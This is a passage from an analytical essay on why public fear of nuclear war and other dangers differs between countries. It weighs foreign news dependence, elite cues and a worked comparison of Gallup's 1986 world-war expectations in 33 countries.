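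The surveys may also be biased. Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to the Soviet Union's allies, relied on interviews with travellers. RFE/RL's *Radio Free Europe's Audience Reach Behind the Iron Curtain* gives estimates of its weekly audience in five countries from 1963 to 1989, based on these interviews. Blinken OSA's *East Europe Area and Opinion Research* explains that researchers compared groups interviewed in different places and discarded inconsistent results. This would catch an unreliable interviewer, but not a bias common to all the travellers, who may have been richer than their neighbours or more acceptable to the authorities. Ripka quotes W. W. Marsh of Radio Free Europe, who thought the surveys were necessary but "didn't put great stock" in them.

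None of these figures measures fear. A researcher looking for evidence of it could start with RFE/RL's *East European and Chernobyl Events* (1986), an archived study of what East Europeans knew about the accident, where they had heard of it and what they thought of their own media's reporting. If the original answers survive, they might at least show whether people who relied on foreign stations judged the accident differently from those who relied on domestic ones.

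### Whether fear follows the source in time

A real event can raise both coverage in the source country and fear elsewhere, even if nobody in the second country follows the first country's news. To separate the two, a researcher with repeated polls could estimate

change in fear in B = a + b × earlier change in coverage in A + c × change in the danger + error

where A is the source country and B the country that may depend on it. If b is clearly above zero, fear in B follows coverage in A by more than the danger can explain.

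Because changes in the danger are hard to measure, the most useful cases are those in which coverage in country A rises for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as an election campaign or a new film. The television film *The Day After* drew enormous attention in the United States in 1983 but did not make Americans think nuclear war was more imminent. If people in a country that followed American news had become more afraid in the following weeks, while relations between the superpowers stayed the same, they would have been responding to the American coverage rather than adopting Americans' reaction to it.

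In Kalmbach's account of Chernobyl, the French debate began after the German one, as it would if fear had been imported. But a public debate can start without most people becoming more afraid. ECEC's *Chernobyl and European television* provides daily data on coverage, from a statistical study of 33 daily news programmes on 16 European stations between 29 April and 16 May 1986. The organisers warned that the stations were not used to such surveys and differed greatly in structure. A test using these data would also need polls from several countries taken during the same few weeks.

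Van Lente's volume includes graphs of how much each magazine published about nuclear technology each year from 1945 to 1965. Annual totals are too coarse to show whether Dutch coverage followed American coverage by a week or both followed the same bomb test. They could still show a longer delay, such as interest in fallout peaking in one country a year or two before another.

### Language regions as a test

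Comparing language regions within one country avoids many of the problems of comparing countries, because the regions share a government, an army and a foreign policy. Switzerland looks ideal for this because its German, French and Italian speakers can all follow a larger neighbour's media in their own language. Two of those neighbours, West Germany and France, reacted very differently to Chernobyl.

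But Pisani reports in *An exaggerated reaction to a real threat* that Italian-speaking Ticino was the Swiss region worst affected by the fallout, because winds carried radioactive material there and heavy rain brought it down. If people in Ticino had been more afraid than other Swiss, the reason might have been either Italian television or the heavier local fallout.

A better comparison would be between neighbouring French- and German-speaking villages in a bilingual canton such as Fribourg. They would have had similar weather and the same cantonal government, and a researcher could check the radiation readings for each. If the German-speaking villagers had been more worried, and those who watched West German television the most worried, foreign news would be a likely cause. The accounts of Chernobyl above contain no such comparison, so they don't test the prediction about language.

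Translation would be a particular problem here, because one group would answer in French and the other in German. Asking the same questions before and after a burst of foreign coverage would help, because the wording would stay the same while the coverage changed. Interviewers could also question bilingual people in a randomly chosen language to see how much the wording affects their answers.

### Selective editors and shared alliances

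Editors may choose foreign stories that suit what their readers already feel, in which case fear would lead to alarming imports rather than result from them. Van Lente (2009), in *Stories of Atomic Power in Dutch Popular Media*, offers some support for this from the magazine *Panorama*. He studied every issue from 1946 to 1962, as well as the editors' strategies, which drew on market research. In the later 1950s, the magazine carried some of the Dutch government's propaganda for nuclear energy but also undermined it. Van Lente concludes that the magazine mainly reflected and reinforced an increasingly sceptical public mood.

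The Swiss dailies of May 1986 may be another example. Small leaks had presumably happened before Chernobyl, but now readers wanted to know about them. The newspapers took facts from abroad, but Swiss anxiety may have influenced which facts they chose more than French journalists did.

A researcher can measure an editor's selection by comparing what a news agency sent with what the newspaper printed. Suppose an agency sends 50 alarming and 50 reassuring reports about nuclear power, and a newspaper prints 30 of the alarming ones and 10 of the reassuring ones. The editor's choices have raised the share of alarming reports from half to three-quarters. If fear rises before this difference grows, the editor is probably following the readers. Researchers can also study people who watch foreign television directly, because no domestic editor has chosen the stories for them, although they have chosen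 the channel.

Alliances are harder to account for because allies have the same enemies and often the same missiles on their soil. Their publics may therefore become afraid at the same time without reading each other's newspapers. American forces installed short-range nuclear weapons in West Germany in 1953. Two years later, a military exercise called Carte Blanche simulated a Soviet attack on the country, and newspapers described what would be left of West Germany afterward. A West German who became more afraid after reading such a report was reacting to a danger at home, even if the Americans had supplied the weapons.

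A researcher can separate the effect of alliances on fear from the effect of foreign sources by comparing publics that share an alliance but not sources, or the reverse. The Cold War may offer suitable pairs.

| Pair | Shared language | Shared alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Americans and English-speaking Canadians | Yes | Yes |
| West Germans and German-speaking Swiss | Yes | No |
| West Germans and Dutch | No | Yes |
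| West Germans and Finns | No | No |

Fear among German-speaking Swiss should have risen and fallen with West German fear more closely than Finnish fear did if shared media matter, and Dutch fear should have done so if alliances matter. Canada is a less useful test because either shared media or the alliance could explain any resemblance between Canadian and American expectations of war. Similar care is needed with Latin American expectations of war and with countries that learn about AI from American sources. The Swiss comparison also needs an adjustment for distance, since a war in West Germany would have been much closer to Zurich than to Helsinki.

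## Testing whether elites raise or calm fear

Much domestic and foreign news about a danger reports what politicians, officials and experts have said. There is good evidence that disagreement among leaders divides the public, but much weaker evidence that reassurance from leaders makes people less afraid, partly because many studies measure support for a policy instead of fear.

### How leaders' statements become survey answers

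The political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of how leaders shape public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People receive messages from leaders, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them. People accept the messages that fit their loyalties and reject many of the others. When an interviewer asks for their opinion, they answer from whichever accepted ideas come to mind most easily. The chance that someone gives an alarmed answer is therefore roughly the share of their ideas about the danger that are alarming.

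Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and each makes ten statements about a danger. People who follow politics closely hear eight of each party's statements, and other people hear two of each. Everyone accepts 90 percent of what they hear from their own party and 30 percent of what they hear from the other. Each person starts with two alarming ideas and two reassuring ones.

If every statement is alarming, an attentive person accepts 7.2 statements from one party and 2.4 from the other. Including the two alarming ideas they started with, they now hold 11.6 alarming ideas out of 13.6, which gives an 85 percent chance of an alarmed answer. The other percentages are calculated the same way.

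| What the parties say | Attentive supporters of A | Attentive supporters of B | Other supporters of A | Other supporters of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarming | 85 | 85 | 69 | 69 |
| A alarming, B reassuring | 68 | 32 | 59 | 41 |
| Both reassuring | 15 | 15 | 31 | 31 |

When the parties agree, they move everyone in the same direction, and attentive people the most. If they disagree, the national average stays at 50 percent, but a gap opens between their supporters that is about twice as wide among attentive people. Division therefore raises average fear if the parties used to agree that the danger was small, and lowers it if they used to agree that it was grave. Anyone who attributes a national difference to divided elites in one country also needs to say what the other country's elites agree about.

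Which messages people receive depends partly on journalists. In 1990 W. Lance Bennett, another political scientist, proposed that news organisations "index" their coverage to official debate, mostly reporting the range of views among leading politicians and officials. A scientist who warns of a danger that both the government and the main opposition call remote would then get little coverage, but might get much more if the opposition changed its mind. Foreign news can weaken this effect, as it did after Chernobyl, when news from West Germany led the French to take up the question of fallout.

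### The missile dispute

In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American nuclear missiles in western Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. West Germany's Social Democratic chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, supported the decision, but about 300,000 people demonstrated against it in Bonn in October 1981. His party lost power in the autumn of 1982, and a year later its congress voted overwhelmingly against the missiles. In France the Socialist president, François Mitterrand, supported the deployment and urged the West German parliament to stand by it.

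Flynn and Rattinger, in *The Public and Atlantic Defense*, compared opinion in seven NATO countries. In West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, people attached more importance to nuclear issues as their country's main left-wing party turned against the missiles. Supporters of different parties disagreed least about defence in France and the United States, probably because no party there was trying to lead the protests or benefit from them. In France in 1983, as in West Germany before the autumn of 1982, the left was in office and responsible for official policy.

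This fits Zaller's model and indexing, but France also differed from West Germany in ways that had nothing to do with its parties. It had its own nuclear weapons, and none of the new missiles were going there. Katrin Rücker wrote a chapter on why France had no comparable debate about an "accidental Armageddon" for *Nuclear Threats, Nuclear Fear, and the Cold War of the 1980s*, a collection edited by Conze, Klimke and Varon.

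Party loyalty also had limits. Supporters of different parties sometimes differed by more than 30 or even 40 percentage points, but in the summer of 1983 about 60 percent of Christian Democratic voters in West Germany preferred further negotiations to deploying the missiles, although their party supported deployment. About 60 percent of Green voters considered NATO indispensable. Flynn and Rattinger concluded that public opinion had changed far less than one would expect from the intensity of the politicians' argument.

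It is also unclear whether people in these countries became more afraid. The dispute raised the priority they gave to nuclear weapons in surveys, which is weaker evidence of worry. Flynn and Rattinger would have expected personal concern to make people better informed or more interested, but there was little sign of either. Some people may have called the issue important because everyone around them, including politicians they trusted, was saying so. The issue influenced many votes in the British election of 1983 but had only a marginal effect on the West German one.

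Leaders who warned about the Soviet Union had less success. Western publics distrusted it and knew that its forces were growing, but this did not make them feel more directly threatened. They worried more that the arms race itself might lead to war. Flynn and Rattinger advised governments not to justify their defence policies mainly by the Soviet threat, since people who didn't already perceive that threat were unlikely to be persuaded.

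Gallup's 1986 poll is a further reason for caution. Far fewer West Germans than Americans put the chance of a world war at 50% or more, even though American parties had been less divided over defence. If the missile dispute had convinced many West Germans that war was likely, the effect had apparently faded by 1986.

### Official advice after Chernobyl

After the reactor accident in 1986, what officials told the public differed more sharply. In West Germany, a federal commission recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). The state of Hesse, where the Greens shared power, set its limit at 20. In France, the agriculture ministry announced on 6 May that distance had spared the country from fallout entirely.

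If conflicting advice frightens people and united reassurance calms them, West Germans should have been more alarmed than the French, and the debate described earlier suggests that they were. But Germany also seems to have received far more fallout than France. That alone could have made its public more frightened, so comparing the two countries provides little evidence about the effect of official advice.

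As with the Swiss villages, comparing neighbouring places with similar contamination would be much more informative. Alsace followed French advice, while Baden, across the Rhine, followed West German advice, although many Alsatians could also watch German television. Towns on either side of Hesse's border would be better still, because they shared a language, national news and a federal government. If people in Hesse were more worried at the same level of contamination, its stricter limit might have alarmed them. But Hesse might also have set that limit because voters were already worried, so the researcher would need to know how people on each side of the border had felt about nuclear power before the accident.

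The French reaction shows why the date of a survey matters. Reassurance may have worked for the first few days, but once journalists began to accuse the state of misleading people, its officials became less believable. In Zaller's terms, people still received the message but no longer accepted it. Polls in the first week of May and at the end of the month could have led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether official calm reduces fear.

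### Agreement about nuclear power

People often cite France as a country where united elites made the public comfortable with nuclear energy. France had the highest density of nuclear power plants in Europe, according to *Perception of Nuclear Energy and Coal in France and the Netherlands* (Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet, 1995). Nuclear power met much more resistance in the United States. *Nuclear power and the public* (Slovic, Flynn and colleagues, 2000) compared opinion in the two countries to test whether the French perceived less risk.

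The French considered nuclear power at least as risky as Americans did. They were more willing to accept it because they saw a greater need for it and had more trust in the scientists, companies and officials in charge. They were also more willing to leave decisions to experts and the government. A researcher who used the lack of opposition in France as a measure of fear would have wrongly concluded that the French were less afraid.

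Within each country, people with more trust perceived less risk, but the French had more trust than Americans and still perceived at least as much risk. Something else must have raised the French ratings. The French may be more fearful in general, since in 2000 they were more afraid than the Dutch or the British of most of the other dangers Eurobarometer asked about. If they also tend to rate all hazards as riskier than Americans do, similar ratings for nuclear power could conceal a calming effect of French elites. Subtracting each country's average rating of unrelated hazards from its rating of nuclear power would help check this.

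Without that adjustment, the comparison suggests only that agreement among elites reduces opposition to a dangerous technology, perhaps because people come to see it as necessary and competently run. They may still think it dangerous. The French may likewise have still seen nuclear war as a danger during the missile dispute.

### American opinion on climate change

American opinion on climate change allows a more detailed test because pollsters asked about it often while the parties' positions were changing. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007, then fell to 28 percent in 2010.

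*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) tried to explain such movements. It combined 74 surveys, with 84,086 respondents and 14 different questions, into an index of public concern for each quarter from 2002 to 2010. The usual way to build such an index is to compare each question only with itself, because simply averaging the answers would make concern seem to fall in any quarter when pollsters asked a severely worded question. If 40 percent give the worried answer to a question in one quarter and 44 percent in a later one, concern on that question has risen by a tenth. The index combines such changes across all the questions.

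The index values correspond roughly to the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012) reports that the index stayed between about 41 and 45 from 2002 to 2005, rose to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007 and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. It rose again in the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives was debating a climate bill, and then returned to its earlier level.

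Brulle and colleagues compared the index with several possible causes. They measured political leaders' activity by counting congressional hearings, votes on climate bills, and statements on climate change in congressional press releases. The other possible causes were extreme weather, scientific publications, news coverage and campaigning, including the attention given to Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. They also allowed for unemployment, economic output, the price of oil and war deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan.

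The two strongest effects came from the parties. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress issued more statements calling for action, and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills more often. The state of the economy came next. Routine scientific papers made no difference, while major reports and articles in popular science magazines had a slight effect. Concern was also higher when there was more news coverage, but the amount of coverage depended largely on what politicians and campaigners were saying. This fits indexing, and leaders may therefore have influenced the public through the news as well as directly.

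The whole model explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in concern, according to *Robert Brulle* (Solving for Pattern, 2013). But the nine years of data contain only 36 quarters, and the researchers listed 18 measures, even with their three counts of news stories treated as one. If all 18 went into the same equation, replacing them with random numbers would still explain about half of the variation on average. The 80 percent also covers the whole model, so it doesn't show how much the parties contributed. The sharpest fall in concern is especially hard to interpret because Republican opposition grew in 2008 just as the financial crisis raised unemployment.

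Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national concern, but it could still have affected the people who experienced it. *Climate Politics in the United States* (Bombardini, Finan and colleagues, 2025) examines local voting from 2000 to 2020, holding candidates' positions constant. Democrats gained votes where the local climate had changed more. Votes do not measure fear, but the result suggests that experience can matter even when elites' messages stay the same.

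Polls broken down by party support the idea that elites shape public fear, but they also show its limits. Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 77 percent in January 2007 to 57 percent in October 2009. Among Republicans it fell from 62 to 35 percent. If about 30 percent of the public were Republicans at both dates, their 27-point fall accounts for only 8 points of the 20-point national fall, and belief among everyone else must have fallen by about 17 points. That drop is hard to explain by Republican leaders persuading their own supporters. The recession, or confusion among people who trusted neither party, may have contributed more.

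Still, people did divide in the way Zaller's model predicts. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) analysed Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party had a growing influence on environmental concern. People seemed to divide by party only as they became better informed and learned where their party's leaders stood. This pattern may be unusual outside the United States. Researchers who compared the country with others did not find that political interest pushed conservatives and liberals apart in the same way elsewhere.

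Party leaders can also influence their opponents' supporters, but not always in the direction they want. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) compared doubts about climate science in nearly 200 polls with party leaders' statements in the news. Messages from Democratic leaders were associated with more scepticism among Republicans, which they argued was a backlash. An experiment with 3,000 Americans provided further evidence. In the simple version of Zaller's model, people merely ignore the other party's messages, so a backlash would make elite division even more polarising than the earlier table suggests.

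By 2025, 78 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans saw climate change as a serious threat, according to Green Queen's *In Trump's America, Only 14% of Republicans Call Climate Change A Threat*. The national figure was 48 percent. The 64-point gap between the parties is larger than the gap between Portugal and the Netherlands in fear of world war in 2000. A country where half of each party is worried could have almost the same average as the United States, so comparisons between countries should include a breakdown by party.

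But not all Republicans had adopted their leaders' position. In a Pew survey cited in the Survey Center on American Life's *Toward a Climate Change Consensus*, 59 percent agreed with their party on climate change, compared with about 80 percent on immigration, gun policy and health care. Only 9 percent agreed with the Democrats, and 29 percent with neither party.

### Whether elites lead or follow

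One objection to all of this evidence is that politicians may be following the public. A party that notices its voters becoming anxious has good reason to adopt their concerns, and anxious voters may move to a party that already shares them. Either would produce the same match between leaders and supporters. Flynn and Rattinger thought that influence ran both ways in the missile dispute, and that it was extremely difficult to tell whether politicians or the public had started it.

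The order of events in West Germany gives the objection some support. Hundreds of thousands of people were protesting before the Social Democrats turned against the missiles, so the party followed the movement. But protesters are only part of the public, and a movement may first persuade a party, which then persuades people who would never have gone to a demonstration.

Chatham House, a British research institute, describes a similar feedback loop between public and political concern about nuclear weapons. One of its examples is a campaign against nuclear tests that drew on a study of more than 320,000 milk teeth from children in St Louis. The teeth contained dangerous levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance produced by the tests. Chatham House says the campaign played a major part in convincing President Kennedy to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. Boyer's account of public apathy suggests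 that the treaty then reduced public concern by helping people stop thinking about the danger.

Repeated surveys can help establish whether leaders' statements or public fear came first. A researcher can test whether statements in one month predict fear in the next, after allowing for how afraid people already were, and whether fear predicts later statements. If only the first relationship appears, elites are probably influencing public fear. But a politician may speak out because a crisis is coming, or because private polls show that the public is about to become worried. In either case, the statement would come before the fear without causing it.

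The American climate data are too coarse to show whether elites led or followed public concern. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, date the start of the fall in concern to late 2007, after Republicans had begun to question the danger more insistently. Republican votes against environmental bills did not start to increase until 2008. Whether elites led or followed therefore depends on whether they are judged by their statements or their votes. The brief rise in concern in the second quarter of 2009 coincided with a burst of Democratic statements, but quarterly data cannot show which came first.

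A party's change of position is better evidence if it happened for reasons unrelated to the danger. Schmidt's coalition broke up in 1982 largely over economic policy, and losing office made it easier for the Social Democrats to oppose the missiles. A researcher with polls from before and after could compare the change in fear among Social Democratic supporters with the change among Christian Democratic supporters. They would also have to check that anxious voters had not switched to the Social Democrats, ideally by questioning the same people both times.

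Survey experiments deal with the problem of order more directly, because researchers randomly choose who sees a leader's position. Most have measured opinions about policies. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed several and found that a party's support for a policy makes its own supporters favour the policy more and its opponents favour it less. Skytte, in *The effect of real-news party cues*, tested 70 real news articles on 12,177 Americans, in versions with and without the parties' positions, and found that the positions mostly had modest effects.

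How much people know about the subject matters too. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, a paper accepted for publication in 2026, reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of parties, but thinking harder about it did not. Robison found in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* that people also follow their party less when they learn that it took its position because of lobbyists or donors. If the same is true of fear, leaders should influence it most when people know little about the danger and believe the leaders are sincere.

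To test that, an experiment would need to measure fear itself. A researcher could randomly assign people in each of two countries to four groups. One group would read that leaders of both main parties consider nuclear war a serious danger, another that both consider it a remote one, and a third that they disagree. The fourth would read nothing about leaders. Everyone would then answer separate questions about how likely nuclear war is, how much it worries them and how much priority it deserves. If reassurance made people more willing to accept a government's nuclear policy but no less worried, that would support the interpretation of the French results on nuclear power.

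A single paragraph in a survey is a weak substitute for years of speeches and news reports, so a small effect would not prove that elites have little influence. A large effect might disappear within days. Surveying the same people again a month later would show how long it lasted, and therefore how often leaders would have to repeat the message to maintain a difference between the two countries.

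## A worked comparison: expectations of world war in 33 countries in 1986

The 1986 poll that found Americans much gloomier than West Germans was part of an international survey, so it allows a rough test of all three explanations on the same data. Every year, institutes in the Gallup International network asked random samples of people in their own countries to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) reprints the share in each country who put the chance at 50 percent or more.

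| Group | At least even odds of world war (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Borders the Soviet Union or its Warsaw Pact allies | Norway 21, Austria 20, Greece 18, West Germany 18, Finland 17, Turkey 15 | 18.2 |
| Britain and Ireland | Ireland 25, Britain 20 | 22.5 |
| Rest of western Europe | Portugal 25, Belgium 24, France 24, Italy 22, Spain 22, Denmark 18, Luxembourg 18, Switzerland 18, Sweden 15, Netherlands 14 | 20.0 |
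| Latin America | Ecuador 45, Chile 43, Colombia 42, Uruguay 38, Brazil 34, Argentina 30 | 38.7 |
| North America and Australia | United States 49, Australia 38, Canada 34 | 40.3 |
| Asia | India 32, Philippines 27, South Korea 19, Hong Kong 17, Japan 15 | 22.0 |
| South Africa | Black people 49, white people 33 | 41.0 |

The averages count every figure equally. Gallup reported black and white South Africans separately, so the 33 countries produce 34 figures.

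The question measured only how likely people thought a world war was, although Slemrod's title mentions fear. The answers are also a poor guide to how much priority people gave the threat. In January 1986, 11 percent of Americans named nuclear war and the arms race as the country's most pressing problem, while 18 percent named unemployment or a recession, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

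About 77 percent of the variation is between regions when the countries are grouped into Europe, Latin America, Asia, South Africa, and North America with Australia. Within Europe the figures range only from 14 to 25 percent, and some of that spread is probably chance. Slemrod doesn't give the sample sizes, but with 1,000 people surveyed in each country, the figures for two equally pessimistic European publics could easily differ by 3 points.

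### Nearness to the front line

People in the countries nearest to the Soviet armies were about half as likely as Latin Americans to expect a world war. Distance alone would predict the opposite. But Latin America differs from Europe in many ways, so it is safer to look first at the 18 European countries, including Turkey.

| Feature of a European country | Average with it | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
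| Border with the Soviet Union or the Warsaw Pact | 18.2 (6 countries) | 20.4 (12) |
| NATO membership | 19.9 (13) | 19.0 (5) |
| Chosen as a site for NATO's new missiles | 19.6 (5) | 19.7 (13) |
| Mainly Catholic population | 22.5 (8) | 17.4 (10) |

Countries bordering the Soviet bloc differed from the others by about 2 percentage points, and NATO members differed from non-members by about 1. Habituation to the threat therefore explains little within Europe, because people farther from the border were almost as calm as those near it. Involvement in the conflict also explains little. It would fit the American figure of 49 percent, but Britain and France also had nuclear weapons and belonged to NATO, and their figures were 20 and 24 percent.

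Japan, Hong Kong and South Korea, all close to a Communist power, averaged 17 percent, compared with 29.5 percent in India and the Philippines. People closer to the threat again appear to have been calmer, but India also borders China, and the three calmer places were richer.

Distance may also have affected how people understood the question. In the American polls that Mueller followed, respondents were asked whether the United States would fight in another world war. Gallup International asked only whether a world war would break out. A Chilean could give even odds to a world war without expecting Chile to fight in it, while a West German could hardly imagine one that spared West Germany. If people resist putting high odds on their own destruction, those in front-line countries would give lower odds even if nobody there had got used to the danger. Pollsters could test this by asking about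 both "a world war" and "a world war involving this country".

### American news and national leaders

The figures for Latin America were high, with Ecuador and Chile within 6 points of the United States. This fits dependence on foreign news sources fairly well if Latin American newspapers took most of their news about the superpowers from American agencies, which seems plausible.

Canada fits this explanation less well. Canadians could watch American television directly, yet the share who expected a world war was 15 points lower than in the United States, and also lower than in Ecuador, Chile and Colombia. Britain and Japan fit even worse. Britain shared a language and an alliance with the United States, and Japan was a close ally that hosted American bases, but 20 percent of people in Britain and 15 percent in Japan expected a world war. Exposure to American views of the danger evidently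 wasn't enough to produce American levels of pessimism.

The explanation might still hold if Britain and Japan, which had large news organisations of their own, were exposed to American sources without depending on them. This is a reasonable argument, but it is easy to make after seeing the results. Testing it would require measuring dependence independently of the survey answers, for example by the share of foreign news that newspapers in Quito, Toronto, London and Tokyo copied from American agencies in 1986. The argument would be wrong if London's papers copied as large a share as Quito's.

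Expectations also differed between countries that shared a language. The five Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America averaged 39.6 percent, compared with 22 percent in Spain. Brazil was 9 points above Portugal, and the United States, Canada and Australia averaged almost 18 points more than Britain and Ireland.

In Belgium, where nearly 60 percent of people spoke Dutch and most of the rest spoke French, 24 percent expected a world war, compared with 14 percent in the Netherlands. If Dutch-speaking Belgians had expected war at the same rate as people in the Netherlands, about 38 percent of French-speaking Belgians would have had to expect it to produce the national figure. That is far above the figure for France, so Dutch-speaking Belgians were probably more pessimistic than people in the Netherlands.

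The table provides little evidence about elite framing because nobody has a matching record of what leaders in the 33 countries were telling their publics. But the missile dispute does identify some countries where leaders had argued publicly about nuclear weapons. The five countries chosen to host the missiles (West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands) had almost the same average as the other 13 European countries. West Germany was also level with neutral Switzerland and 6 points below France, which is further evidence that any effect of the dispute on expectations of war had faded by 1986.

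A single national figure can hide large differences within a country. Black and white South Africans gave answers 16 points apart, a wider gap than between any two countries in Europe. The two groups lived under the same government and equally far from the likely battlefield, but they differed in income, in the leaders they trusted and in the violence they were living through.

### General fearfulness and religion

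Greeks and Portuguese were among the most fearful people in Treisman's European surveys. If a general tendency to worry explained the 1986 results, both countries should be near the top of the European figures. Portugal shares first place with Ireland, but Greece, at 18 percent, is slightly below the European average of 19.7 percent.

This isn't a fair refutation, because Treisman's first European survey took place 14 years later and asked whether people were afraid, not whether war was likely. The Dutch were near the bottom in both surveys. To subtract general fearfulness properly, we would need the same people's answers about other dangers in 1986, which Slemrod's table doesn't include.

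Religion makes the largest difference of the four features compared above, about 5 points, and the six most pessimistic countries in Europe were all mainly Catholic. That agrees with Treisman's finding that Catholic countries tend to be more fearful than Protestant ones, but Orthodox Greece doesn't fit, since he would expect it to be more fearful still. Latin America averaged about 16 points more than even the Catholic countries of Europe, so religion can't explain most of the gap between the two regions. It also can't explain why the United States came first.

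### Three traps in the figures

Slemrod warns that "world war" may have meant different things in different countries, partly because the term is hard to translate precisely. Its meaning for Americans is fairly certain, because throughout the postwar period more than 60 percent believed that a world war would involve nuclear weapons. An Indian or a Colombian might have pictured a war more like the Second World War, which is easier to consider likely than a nuclear one. Interviewers in Spain and Uruguay could use the same Spanish phrase, so translation is a poor explanation for the gap between those two countries, though people there could still have pictured different wars.

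The cut-off point is a less obvious problem, because "at least even odds" includes everyone who answered 5, which is also a convenient answer for someone who has no idea. Two countries could each have 15 percent of people who think war more likely than not, 10 percent who think the chances are even and 20 percent who have no idea. If the last group says "don't know" in one country and "5" in the other, the figures would be 25 and 45 percent, a gap as large as the one between Ireland and Ecuador. Slemrod found that his conclusions about saving did not change when he used people's average answer instead of the cut-off, but a habit of choosing 5 would push up a low average too. The full distribution of answers would help, because such a habit would appear as a spike at 5.

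The 1986 figures are also hard to compare with those for earlier years because of how the tables treat people without an opinion. Slemrod's second table gives averages for 20 rich countries from 1981 to 1984, counting only people who expressed an opinion. His 1986 table appears to count everyone, which makes its percentages lower.

Japan's figure, for instance, fell from 38.0 to 15 percent. If 30 percent of Japanese respondents had no opinion in 1986, the figure among the rest was about 21 percent, and the real fall was 17 points instead of 23. The change in counting could explain the whole fall only if about 60 percent had no opinion, which is hard to believe. In the United States, 10 percent with no opinion would have been enough to explain the fall from 54.5 to 49 percent. Australia is easier to interpret because its figure rose from 32.3 to 38 percent even though the change in counting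 would have lowered it.

### The rise and fall of concern

The year of the survey affects the result as much as the wording does. AMSR, a British archive of market and social research, reports that when Gallup International asked about world war in 1977, 20 percent of people in the European Community and 37 percent of American voters thought the chance was at least even. The nine countries that then made up the Community averaged 34.5 percent among people with an opinion between 1981 and 1984, and 20.3 percent in 1986.

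Western Europeans seem to have become much more pessimistic in the early 1980s and then less so by 1986. Americans became more pessimistic too, but took longer to recover. Late in 1981, TIME found that 63 percent saw a real chance of a nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years, though "a real chance" is a lower bar than even odds. Nearly half of Americans still gave at least even odds of a world war in 1986, and the figure did not fall to 29 percent until 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan*, by March of that year Americans thought tensions with the Soviet Union were at their lowest since the Cold War began, and most were worried that Japan had overtaken them economically.

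Part of the 1986 gap may therefore reflect a difference in timing. If West Germans were still at 18 percent in 1989, the gap had shrunk from 31 points to 11. Someone who had seen only the 1989 figures would have had a much smaller gap to explain, and might not have looked for deep differences between the two publics.

The order of the countries wasn't stable either. Across the 20 countries in Slemrod's second table, the correlation between the 1981–84 and 1986 figures is about 0.6, but it drops to about 0.3 without the United States. Spain, at 48.7 percent, was second only to the United States in the early 1980s, but was close to the European average in 1986. Australians were slightly less pessimistic than West Germans in the first period and 20 points more pessimistic in the second. Spain's religion and distance from Moscow stayed the same in those years, and Australians had American news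 throughout. Lasting features like these can at best explain the part of the pattern that stayed the same, which was small outside the United States.

By 2017, British and American expectations were similar. YouGov found that 64 percent of Americans and 61 percent of Britons thought the world was close to a major war. The Independent reported that the poll covered 9,000 people in nine countries and that Americans were still the most likely to predict a world war. The wording had changed too much to show that the old 29-point gap had closed, but a gap rooted in national character would be unlikely to shrink to 3 points because of wording alone.

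Psychologists lost interest in the subject soon after the public did. Kause and colleagues list a 1992 article by Schatz and Fiske among the last major reviews of how people respond to nuclear weapons. Polls like Gallup's therefore remain the main record of how far concern fell in each country.

### Why 33 countries are not enough

A regression across the 33 countries cannot reliably separate these explanations, because they overlap. All six Latin American countries were far from the likely battlefield and mainly Catholic, and all probably relied on American news. They were also poorer than most of western Europe, and people there may have shared a style of answering surveys. If Latin America is 19 points above Europe, the regression can attribute those points to distance, religion, news, poverty or response style, or divide them in almost any proportion, and fit these six countries equally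 well.

The uncertainty in the estimated effect of one explanation, such as distance, follows from a standard formula:

variance of the estimate = σ² / [(n − 1) × s² × (1 − R²)]

Here n is the number of countries, s² measures how much distance varies between them, σ² is the variation in people's answers that the regression doesn't explain, and R² is the share of the variation in distance that the other explanations can predict. If R² is zero, (n − 1)(1 − R²) is 32. If the other explanations predict 90 percent of the variation in distance, it falls to 3.2, and the estimate is no more precise than one from about four countries in which distance was unrelated to religion, income or news.

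Only the few countries that break the pattern help to separate the explanations. Turkey was poor, but relatively few people there expected a world war. India was neither Catholic nor an American ally, yet its figure of 32 percent was well above any in Europe, which counts somewhat against both religion and American influence as explanations. But India is only one country, and a badly translated question there could invalidate that inference. Neighbouring countries also tend to resemble each other for reasons that nobody has measured, so six Latin American countries provide much less evidence than six countries scattered around the world.

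### Fear of war and saving

Slemrod collected these figures to test whether people save less when they expect a catastrophic war, since he reasoned that they have less reason to save. His result shows how fragile comparisons between a few countries can be. Using the 20 countries with data for 1981 to 1984, he compared each country's private saving as a share of income with the share of people who put the chance of a world war at 50% or more. He adjusted for income growth, the proportions of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions and the share of older men still working.

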